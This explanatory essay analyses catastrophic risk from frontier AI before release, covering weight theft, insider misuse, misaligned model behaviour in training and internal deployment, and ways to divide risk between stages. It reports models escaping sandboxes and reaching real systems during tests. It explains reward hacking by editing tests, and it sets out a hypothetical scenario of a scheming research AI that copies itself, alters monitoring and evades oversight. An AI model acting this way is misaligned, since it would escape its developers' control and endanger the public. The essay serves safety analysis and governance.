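# Catastrophic risk inside AI companies before a model is released, and its share of the total

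## What counts as a risk before release, and why compare it with the risk after?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that builds one spends months training it, tests it, and usually uses it for its own coding and research before releasing it. Release is when people or organisations outside the company can first use the model, though some models are never released.

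Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Release risk is the part of it that exists because people outside the company can use a model or are exposed to it. Pre-release risk arises while the model is still inside the company, where an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it, or the model could pursue goals its developers never intended (misalignment). Most AI safety practice developed around release. How the total divides between the two is an open question, and there is no accepted measurement of it.

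### From pretraining to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text. At this stage the model takes no actions and has no tools. Only the staff who run the training and anyone who breaks into their computers can reach it. They could take the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever has the weights can run it. Engineers also save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Safeguards at this stage therefore include securing the weights, as well as filtering the training text. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes early evidence that filtering can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but fails against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

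In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Many of the tasks involve writing and running code, so the model now acts on a computer. The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated software environment. According to OpenAI's November 2026 policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company relies on sandboxes during research, and on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use the model.

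In 2026 OpenAI's training sandboxes kept some outside connections for logging, metrics and authentication, and the company's own attack tests found weaknesses in almost every one of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In October OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models without internet access. Its researchers also track signs of misalignment from one training step to the next and use them in deciding whether to continue the run, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

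Testing overlaps with training, because evaluators test checkpoints as well as the finished model. It also gives more people access. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers had access to successive snapshots of the model over several months, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is known to have had access to GPT-5 for three weeks, but Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) caution in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that testing inside OpenAI may have lasted longer.

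Testers often use a version of a model with fewer safeguards than the public will get. To learn the worst a model can do, they use a "helpful-only" version, which also complies with harmful requests. Anthropic gave participants in a virology trial such a version of Claude Mythos Preview, its 2026 model with advanced skills in cyberattack. With refusals switched off, the sandbox is the only safeguard left. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested without their usual guardrails escaped their sandbox through a software vulnerability and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

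Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model for practical work, and it sharply increases what the model can reach. OpenAI's employees can connect a model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November statement. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines and the weights. The work itself can also be sensitive, because a model may help build and evaluate its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for jobs that shape the developer's own research and infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research.

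Outsiders know much less about the safeguards at this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies may protect internal models less than public ones, because safeguards often reduce capability and companies have less commercial reason to invest in safety when a model has no customers. The paper calls this speculative because little information is available to outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks whose limited internal use revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

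The length of this stage varies. GPT-4 spent about six months inside OpenAI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available to Anthropic's staff from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later.

A model can be released more or less widely. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general commercial release. Other companies offer a chatbot, sell access through an API (which lets outside software send requests to the model), or publish the weights for anyone to copy. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as a release, because they have it only to examine it. Once released, a model can reach whatever its users connect it to. Safeguards against misuse are usually most complete at this stage, and they include training the model to refuse harmful requests, content filters, terms of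 use, and account monitoring. But someone who has the weights can remove the refusals through further training and run the model without the other safeguards.

### Two readings of "pre-deployment"

Writers on AI safety use "pre-deployment" in two senses, depending on what they count as deployment. Stix and colleagues include internal use, which they define as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". In this narrow sense, only training and testing are pre-deployment. Ziosi and colleagues describe the deployment decision as the decision to release a system. In this wide sense, "pre-deployment" also covers the weeks or months in which the company itself uses the model before release.

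Whether a company has tested a model before deployment can depend on which reading is used. Suppose it runs its dangerous-capability tests after staff have used the model for a month but before customers get it. The tests came before deployment on the wide reading but a month late on the narrow one, and a model that was going to sabotage the company's code would have had that month to do so. The same ambiguity affects how safety documents are read. The training guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 apply only to reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported the company's caveat that they do not extend to internal or external deployment. A reader who took "before deployment" in the wide sense would wrongly assume that the guidelines cover internal use.

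From here on, we use "pre-release" in the broad sense, to cover training, testing and internal deployment. We note where an argument applies only to training and testing.

Some cases are hard to classify under the wide reading. Companies keep using their models after release, and Delaney and colleagues count as "internal use" the in-house versions of public models that have extra capabilities, broader access or weaker filters. Such a version carries much the same dangers as an unreleased model, even though the public has a different version of it. If a model never leaves the company, all of its risk counts as pre-release. Stix and colleagues think it very likely that Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build a superintelligent system as its only product, would keep all its earlier models inside the company.

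### How testing before release became the norm

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an influential paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. It proposed that developers assess each frontier model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, then use the result to decide whether and how to deploy it. A model with no severe risk would need no extra restrictions. If the assessment left notable uncertainty, the developer would limit who could receive the weights and monitor the model for a period such as twelve months. If some uses were dangerous and others safe, the developer would add guardrails such as identity checks on customers. If severe risks remained that the developer could not confidently reduce, it would not deploy the model.

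The paper also addressed the stages before deployment. It called for tests on checkpoints during training, in case dangerous capabilities appeared partway through, and for developers to protect an undeployed dangerous model from theft and consider deleting it. In an expert survey it cited, with 51 respondents, 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risk before deployment and 94% that they should also do so before training. But each rung of the ladder specifies only what access outsiders may have. A company that reached the top rung and did not release its model would have passed the main decision point with the model still on its servers. The paper advised significant caution in any further experiments with such a model, close consultation with independent safety experts, and possibly regulatory approval.

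Company policy followed a similar pattern, with exceptions at the highest capability levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, regardless of deployment plans. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared companies' safety policies and found evaluations scheduled during training, before deployment and after it.

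The commitment to test early has existed on paper for some time, but in practice the focus is still on release. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues treated the deployment decision as a decision about release, and found that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to deploy a model internally. They listed governance of that internal decision among the field's unsolved problems and classed it as a failure of implementation, which suggests that the principle is no longer much disputed.

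The latest proposal came from OpenAI in September, after its incidents of 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like that documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, but described this as an aspiration. The proposal would add a decision point during training, months before release.

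### Why a car is a poor model

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) makes the best-known case against judging a model mainly at release. It observes that testing before sale is standard for products whose main danger is to the buyer. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards. A car still in the factory threatens almost nobody outside it, so testing it before it leaves is early enough. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's servers, through theft, misuse by staff, or its own conduct. METR preferred to compare AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before anyone uses the results.

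METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end the risk from customers by withdrawing the model, and the risk from staff by forbidding them to use it, but a thief can still take the weights. Deleting the weights would remove that risk only if no copy had already left the company, and a company has strong financial reasons to keep what it spent months training.

METR acknowledged limits to its argument. It accepted that testing before release prevents many harms, including criminals' use of a model for cyberattacks and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. It called such testing probably necessary though insufficient, and did not want companies to stop. It also granted that a framework centred on release makes sense if AI resembles ordinary products and most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. Whether most of the risk does come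 from those sources depends on how large it is before release compared with after, which METR did not estimate. Its essay establishes only that pre-release risk exists and that testing at the point of release misses some of it.

METR's complaint is also partly about timing. Tests run after internal use has begun can't prevent misuse by staff in the meantime. As a minimum, METR asked for checks for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. These could help prevent such misuse, but they would still miss misbehaviour during training.

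### What depends on the comparison

If nearly all the danger came from outside users, one thorough test shortly before release would almost be enough, and earlier tests would mostly add cost. But if a large part of it arises inside the company, tests have to start at the training checkpoints and be repeated before staff get access.

The tests also differ in content. An evaluator worried about customers checks what a stranger could get out of the model, such as whether he could trick it into helping with a pathogen and whether the filters would catch him. A model could pass all of these tests and still fail the ones for risk inside the company, which require different evidence. Delaney and colleagues would have developers report how a model behaves in "honeypots" (staged situations that tempt it to misbehave), what permissions it holds, and how well monitoring covers its work. For the risk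 from dangerous insiders, they suggest records of staff vetting and of how many people have each level of access.

Comparing the risks before and after release helps a company decide how to divide its money, computing power and staff time. Better refusals and filters do little to stop an employee who has access to a helpful-only version, and vetting employees does nothing to stop a criminal with a subscription. Some measures also delay the product. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with capability, and that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments. Whether that pause was too long or far too short depends on how much of the total risk comes from internal development and testing.

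There is less evidence about risk before release than after it. Once a model is released, customers, journalists and independent researchers find faults, and companies often respond. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment has no such outside check. A count of known problems will therefore tend to understate what happens before release. Outside assessors could narrow this gap. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), whose first assessments concentrate on training and internal use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, among other things. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fall short of the employee-level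 access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged two months earlier.

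## How could a catastrophe start before a model is released?

A catastrophe could start inside an AI company in four ways. Someone could steal the model's weights. A few people with access could use the model to take power for themselves. The model could do harm that nobody asked for while the company is training and testing it, or it could do so later, once staff are using it. People have already observed some of the steps in each route, but others are still conjecture. The routes differ in whether the company could end the danger by stopping what it is doing.

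### Theft of the weights

The thief might be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, or an employee paid by either. They have to get into the company's systems, copy the weights before anyone stops them, and find enough specialised chips to run the model. Then they, or whoever receives the copy, have to use it to cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure.

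METR points out that training a model is harder to undo than using it, since the stored weights can be stolen even after all work on the model has stopped. Once a thief has the weights, the company can do very little, because it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computers. METR adds that thieves may also want the company's training methods, so that they can build their own models. Deleting the weights would not protect those methods. METR acknowledges that a company gains some security by keeping a model's existence or abilities secret.

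A thief can also remove the model's safeguards, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that he could then distribute the unrestricted version widely. Changing what a model does can be quick. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a model that designed non-toxic drug molecules and altered it to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. These were only designs, and producing a weapon from one is a separate and difficult job.

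Hendrycks and his co-authors were also early to warn about accidents inside AI companies. They compared the danger with Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster, and noted that a developer could accidentally leak a model to the public. A leak can happen without an attacker and is just as hard to undo as a theft. Anthropic has already leaked less dangerous material. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it, and that later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

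The usual scale for how well a company could resist a deliberate attack comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which sets out five security levels. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. At level 4 it can probably stop most standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and at level 5 it could plausibly stop most of those powers' top-priority operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, which would leave them open to a determined state. This rating is the author's own judgement, not the result of an audit. The essay also notes that Anthropic has taken some measures that approach level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. The limit slows down anyone trying to copy out something as large as a model's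 weights.

A draft standard for level 5 suggests how far companies still have to go. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. To withstand such an attacker, a company would need to keep its model weights in sealed enclaves, with a physical limit on how much data can leave, inside a network with no outside connections. Today's commercial AI chips fall short of the standard, partly because their makers do not design them to resist physical attack. The task force behind the draft wants companies to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and says they have to start now because secure buildings and new chips take years. The draft does not rate any company, but it describes some of its requirements as significant departures from current practice, so it gives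 no reason to think the essay's estimate is too low.

Intruders have got into AI companies before. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the same incident, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the gap from an outside tip and closed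 it within hours.

Nobody took any weights in the contractor case, according to The Next Web. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models. This is some evidence of a motive for theft, though copying a model's behavior does not require stealing its weights. Break-ins and unauthorised use are established, but a catastrophe caused with stolen weights is conjecture. The thief would have to succeed at the attack as well as the theft.

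### Misuse by insiders

An employee can misuse a model without stealing anything. They need access to a sufficiently capable version, a reason to do harm, and enough privacy that nobody stops them. METR suggests the reason might be ideological or practical.

The risk of misuse depends heavily on who has access to the model. Stix and colleagues consider three cases, in which a company gives access to all its staff, to selected teams, or only to a few people such as its leadership. With narrower access, fewer people could misuse the model, but fewer would notice if someone did. An insider may also be able to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every request. Stix and colleagues note that an employee who could edit it freely might instruct the model always to act in his own interest. As a loosely related case, they cite reports from 2025, apparently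 confirmed by an engineer at xAI, that the system prompt of the company's Grok 3 model had at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

This route would be catastrophic if it led to a coup. Seizing a government normally takes many people, and some of them may refuse or talk. A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of their work. In the scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may intend to take power from the start, or drift into it while pursuing the company's ordinary aims. The model writes persuasive messages, identifies people who can be manipulated and plans complicated operations, so the group needs few accomplices and leaves few records. Outsiders see no warning signs either. If the model's abilities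 grew through better software, the company would not have had to build conspicuous new data centres.

The group then has to overcome the state. Stix and colleagues list several ways it could do this, taken from 2025 work on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and colleagues. The group could exploit military AI systems that obey illegal orders or have hidden loyalties, or it could hack automated forces and take command of them. It could develop weapons in secret, or gradually turn an industrial lead into a military one. It could also paralyse the government's response before resistance forms.

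Many conditions would have to hold for this to happen. The AI would have to outperform the best human experts at skills such as political persuasion, military command and hacking. Several of the methods also work only if the armed forces depend heavily on AI. If the company supplied that AI, it would already have released a model, at least to the government, so this part of the danger is both a pre-release and a release risk. An insider could plant a hidden loyalty long before then. Stix and colleagues mention an employee who subtly alters the training data so that each new generation of models inherits a loyalty to him. This would endanger people outside the company only once they started using one of those models.

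METR's remedy for this risk is to stop internal use. That works against a rogue engineer if somebody notices him, but it is much less reassuring in the coup scenario, where the people with the authority to stop are the ones carrying out the plot. It also does nothing about tampering already in a model. Thiergart and colleagues propose internal security rules that would vet staff in five tiers and require two people to approve critical operations on a protected model. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Such rules may also fail against the company's leaders, since a chief executive might be able to change them.

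The contractors who used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work show that people abuse their access on a small scale. A company can also have a more capable model than the public does, which is another condition for a catastrophe before release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a model it had no current plans to release externally. This is not evidence that anyone has misused the model. Using an internal model to seize a government is entirely conjecture, and it would require abilities well beyond writing code or finding security flaws.

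### Misaligned action in training and testing

Here the model itself does the harm, and no person has to intend it. The problem can begin with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program and earns one point if the program passes an automatic test. The developers want it to fix the fault, but if it can also access the test files, it can change the test and earn the same point. Over thousands of tasks, the model may learn that looking for access beyond what the task gave it leads to reward.

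Occasional punishment may not be enough to stop training from favoring a shortcut. Suppose the honest method succeeds 40% of the time and the shortcut 90%, and each success earns one point. The developers add a monitor that deducts one point whenever it catches the model taking the shortcut. If it catches 30% of attempts, the shortcut still earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, against 0.4 for the honest method. The monitor has to catch more than half of the attempts before the honest method earns more. Even then, training continues to favor any kind of shortcut that the monitor tends to miss.

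Hendrycks and colleagues call this "proxy gaming", because the model pursues a measurable stand-in for what its developers wanted. Stix and colleagues describe two other ways misalignment can develop. A model can behave well throughout training but differently in conditions the training did not cover. More speculatively, it may have learned to behave well for the wrong reason, such as to please the people who rate it. It would then have no reason to behave well when it believed nobody was rating it.

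A model at this stage may also not have finished the training meant to make it refuse harmful requests and respect limits, so an early checkpoint can have dangerous skills without that restraint. Testers often remove the restraint on purpose, as with the helpful-only versions described earlier. Researchers go further and build "model organisms", which *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes as models trained to misbehave so that people can study the behavior. Some cheat at their tasks, and others pretend to be aligned or hide what they can do. A company will probably never release any of these models, but they may include the worst-behaved ones it ever runs.

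A badly behaved model can do little in a sealed environment. For the harm to spread, the environment must have an opening, and the people watching must miss what the model is doing or react too late. Both the behavior and the openings have occurred. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was running the models without cyber safeguards for the test, and they reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

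One reason to doubt that such behavior could lead to a catastrophe is that a model trying to pass a test gains little from doing anything beyond that. It may break into a computer to get an answer and then stop. The damage would have to be a side effect, which is possible if the model is a very good hacker and happens to reach a critical system such as a power grid, but most computers it might break into are not critical.

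Longer tasks weaken that reassurance. Stix and colleagues cite the "instrumental convergence" hypothesis, that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to gather resources, keep running and avoid interference. A system working on a project for months would have many more chances to do these things than one solving a problem in an hour. It could do them without having any goal of gaining power for its own sake or harming anyone. Nobody has observed a model pursuing such aims persistently enough to threaten human control, so this part of the argument is theoretical for now.

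If the developers notice what is happening in time, they can usually stop it by halting the run or the test. But if the model has already copied itself or left a program running on another machine, that activity will continue. The learned habit also stays in the weights. To remove it, the developers would have to retrain the model successfully or go back to a checkpoint from before the habit formed, which requires knowing when it formed.

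### Misaligned action in internal deployment

Once staff start using a model for real work, they have already given it access to company systems, so it doesn't need to find a way in. A 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues divides the permissions an internal model might have into reading, writing and executing. The model could read the company's code, including the code for its safety monitoring, write much of the code that will train later models, and put its changes into effect, perhaps faster than human reviewers could keep up. When the primer appeared, there was no public evidence of which permissions companies gave their models.

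With that much access, a misaligned model could do lasting harm in several ways. It could sabotage the company's research without leaving the systems it was assigned to work in, for instance by weakening a safety study or giving its developers bad advice. It could also copy its weights to computers outside the company, in effect stealing them. Or it could set up a rogue deployment, running copies of itself on the company's own machines without anyone's knowledge or permission.

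Defences against these dangers are at different stages. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat, and say that measures against hostile states largely cover it too. For example, a physical limit on outgoing data works equally well against a spy or a model trying to move the weights. But it does little against sabotage or a hidden deployment, neither of which requires sending data out. The draft standard does not yet include measures specific to misaligned AI.

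Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out three conditions for this route: the company uses an AI system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and the system is a schemer, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend and hides what it does to pursue them. The overall danger is that such a system could pass its misalignment on to its successors. Apollo, which also published the 2025 primer, concentrates on cases in which the AI system carries out every step itself.

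The first condition is already met, since companies openly describe their use of AI in research. The second is a matter of degree, and Apollo does not assume that the system could carry out every action perfectly or undetected. The third is the most uncertain. Stix and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which frontier models schemed incompetently in controlled settings. These experiments show that a model can behave this way under some conditions, but not that any company has a model with stable hidden goals. A competent schemer would be hard to find because it would be trying to stay hidden. Apollo presents the whole threat model as a hypothesis.

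In the primer's example of how a useful research assistant might become a threat, a company gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. It does well at first, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, and the developers reward it with harder projects, more computing power and less supervision. Then an ethics review delays an experiment, lawyers raise objections, and some of the staff want to change its goal. The system finds that it gets more done by quietly working around these obstacles. Each success strengthens the habit, just as a successful shortcut does in training, until gaining resources and avoiding oversight become aims in themselves. It makes hidden copies of itself, alters the monitoring software and gains a hold on the company's data centres. By the time anyone notices, removing it may be extremely difficult.

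This scenario depends on three large assumptions. The developers have to keep expanding the system's powers without checking its work closely enough. The system has to keep learning from its successes while it works, or later training has to reward them. It also has to avoid detection for a long time, even though one conspicuous mistake could expose it. Avoiding detection is more plausible if many copies are at work and people read only a small part of what they produce.

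Faster AI research could make checks on new models worse. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. They then suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that an AI system doing research raises the factor to nine. The company would then get a normal year's threefold improvement every six months. That doubles the speed of progress, although the primer calls it a tripling. (A tripling would mean a factor of 27 a year, and a year's progress in four months.) At double the speed, reviewers would have half as long to examine each generation of models before the next one replaced it.

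METR's view that stopping internal use of a model ends the risks of that use holds here only if the model has not yet done anything with lasting effects. A company that withdraws a model that has sabotaged its work still has the flawed code and misleading research the model produced. It cannot recall escaped weights, and it has to discover a rogue deployment before it can shut it down. Early detection is therefore far more valuable than it would be if the company could end the danger at any time.

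Companies examine their models for this danger. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists sabotage as its first threat model for autonomous AI. In a separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company concluded that the model had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and showed only limited misalignment in particular contexts. It also argued that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the assessment itself, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. That argument gets weaker as models improve. By August, according to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' capabilities.

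## What would it mean to give each stage a share of the risk?

To give each stage a share of the risk, we need a rule for assigning catastrophes that span more than one stage. A catastrophe may take years to unfold, and the model may be released partway through. Suppose a model acquires a hidden goal in training and passes it on to a successor that it helps to build, and the successor does great harm two years after the public gets access. This is pre-release risk if we classify it by when the cause arose, but release risk if we classify it by when the damage occurred. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether most AI risk arises before release.

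### Harm, origin and prevention

One rule counts a catastrophe as pre-release risk if the damage happens while the model is still inside the company, and as release risk if it happens afterwards. This is the easiest rule to apply, since people usually know when the damage happened.

Another rule assigns a catastrophe to the stage in which its decisive cause arose, such as the training run that produced the hidden goal. Applying it takes more judgement, because most catastrophes have several causes and people can disagree about which was decisive.

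Another way to assign shares is to count each catastrophe towards every stage at which someone could still have stopped it. A catastrophe can then count towards several stages, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

An essay on AI takeover, *Beware delaying public deployment*, shows how much these rules can differ. In its two-step account, a company first uses an AI system internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new system. The new system takes over if it has both the desire and the ability. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next one, and the cycle repeats. The essay places the catastrophe itself after release, but argues that the internal system has already determined its successor's goals by then.

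The essay's example comes from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which a misaligned system fully automates a company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December of that year the successor is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030. The harm comes after release, but its cause is internal deployment. According to the essay, people would have to intervene before December 2027.

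Theft follows a different pattern. If a spy copies the weights a month before release and uses them in an attack a month after it, the harm occurs after release but originates before it. Withholding the model would not prevent the attack, because the spy already has a copy.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of anything. Suppose that a company's work on a new model has a 6% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and that this could happen in only three ways, no two of which can occur together:

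- **Inside harm (1%).** A model does the damage during training, testing or internal use, and the episode is over before any release.
- **Inherited flaw (3%).** An internal model passes a flaw to its successor. The company releases the successor, which then does the harm.
- **Outside misuse (2%).** The company releases a model that works as intended, and someone outside uses it to cause a catastrophe.

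If we assign risk by where the harm occurs, only inside harm counts as pre-release, which makes the pre-release share 1 point out of 6, or 17%. If we assign it by origin, the inherited flaw also counts, because it arose while the company was using the earlier model. The share is then 4 points out of 6, or 67%.

If we go by prevention, each stage's share is the risk it could prevent at its best. Suppose that earlier action, such as better monitoring of internal models, could prevent all the inside harm and all the inherited flaws. Its share would be 4 points, or 67% of the total. Suppose also that a perfect release decision could prevent all the outside misuse but only half the inherited flaws, because no test at that point would reveal the other half. Its share would be 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 points, or 58%.

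| Rule | Before release | At or after release | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm occurs | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| Where the decisive cause arises | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Where someone could prevent it | 67% | 58% | 125% |

The prevention shares add up to 125% because either stage could stop half of the inherited flaws, so those 1.5 points, a quarter of the total, count toward both stages.

Epidemiologists face this problem when they measure a cause of disease by its population attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would disappear if people's exposure to the cause fell to a given level and nothing else changed. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study of smoking, points out that these fractions can add up to more than 100%. Some heart disease results from smoking, inactivity and poor diet together, so the same cases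 count toward all three fractions. The study describes this as an advantage, because a disease with several causes gives doctors several ways to prevent it.

Some methods make the shares add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes one that gives a weight to each combination of causes instead of each single cause. We can treat the invented example in a similar way. Only earlier action could prevent 2.5 of the 6 points (42%), only the release decision could prevent 2 points (33%), and either could prevent the remaining 1.5 (25%). This split is more useful than the bottom row of the table because it separates the risk that the company has two chances to prevent from the risk that it has only one chance to prevent.

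Shares can also be wrong if people estimate them separately. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives a hypothetical case in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. A standard formula, applied to each exposure alone, attributes 16.7% of cancers to the first and 37.5% to the second, or about 54% in all. The true figure for both together is about 44%. The separate shares are too high because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total it divides by. The pre-release and release shares would be too high for the same reason if a different team estimated each one and left the other's risk out of the total.

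Two of the example's assumptions are debatable. The first is that outside misuse originates after release. The model's dangerous knowledge came from its training, so someone could call training the decisive cause of all three routes and put the pre-release share by origin at 100%. The example avoids this by treating the misuser's act as decisive when the model works as its developers intended. That convention is reasonable, but others are possible, so an estimate by origin means little unless its author states which one they used.

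The other is that earlier action cannot prevent any outside misuse. If the company could filter all the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, earlier action could prevent all 6 points, and the prevention shares would be 100% and 58%. The preventable share therefore depends on both the danger and which measures we count as available.

### Share against marginal value

A company deciding where to spend its next million dollars needs to know how much risk the money would remove at each stage. It can't work that out from each stage's share of the risk alone, even if the shares are correct.

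In the example, earlier action can affect 4 points of the risk and the release decision can affect 3.5. Suppose that one more unit of effort would remove 10% of the risk that earlier action can affect, or 30% of the risk that the release decision can affect. That unit would remove 0.4 points if spent on earlier action and 1.05 points if spent on the release decision, even though the release decision has the smaller share. Earlier action would be the better choice only if the unit removed more than 26% of its 4 points. The two percentages could differ this much if good filters for customers' requests already existed and only needed installing, while nobody yet knew how to find a hidden goal in a model.

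The best choice can change after the first unit. Once the company has spent it on the release decision, that decision can still affect 2.45 points of risk, and earlier action can affect 3.55. If the easy improvements to the release decision have run out, a second unit there might remove only 10% of the 2.45 points, or about 0.25 points. The same unit spent on earlier action would remove about 0.36 points. In that case the company should switch to earlier action, even though the dangers inside it haven't changed.

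This conflicts with a common rule of risk management. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a sensible starting point for a company that has no idea how well its measures work. But if the company has some idea, following the rule can waste effort on a large risk that the company can barely reduce.

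In the same work, researchers asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 types of AI risk was to have catastrophic results between late 2025 and late 2030. The experts answered once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific measures, and again assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. With those measures, the average probability fell from 18% to 11% for the concentration of power, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. The experts therefore expected the measures to reduce the slightly smaller risk more.

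These answers are weak evidence about what any particular measure would achieve. The researchers described the measures only briefly, and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. The figures also compare types of risk, so they do not show whether a company would gain more from effort before release or after it.

### What the existing data count

The best-known data on AI risk by stage come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT database that classifies risks from existing frameworks by cause and type of harm. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team classed 13% as pre-deployment and 62% as post-deployment, while 25% either spanned both periods or had no clear timing. The team counted a model as deployed once end users, and not only developers, were using it, so a company's internal use counts as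 pre-deployment, just as it falls under the wide sense of "pre-release".

The 13% is the proportion of listed risks that the team placed before deployment, not a probability. A risk that many documents list adds many entries, however unlikely it is, and an entry about a biased hiring tool counts as much as one about a pandemic. Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture likelihood or severity, and that the appropriate balance between the periods before and after deployment would depend on evidence about likelihood and severity. They suggest that too much attention to risks after deployment could cause people to overlook threats from development itself.

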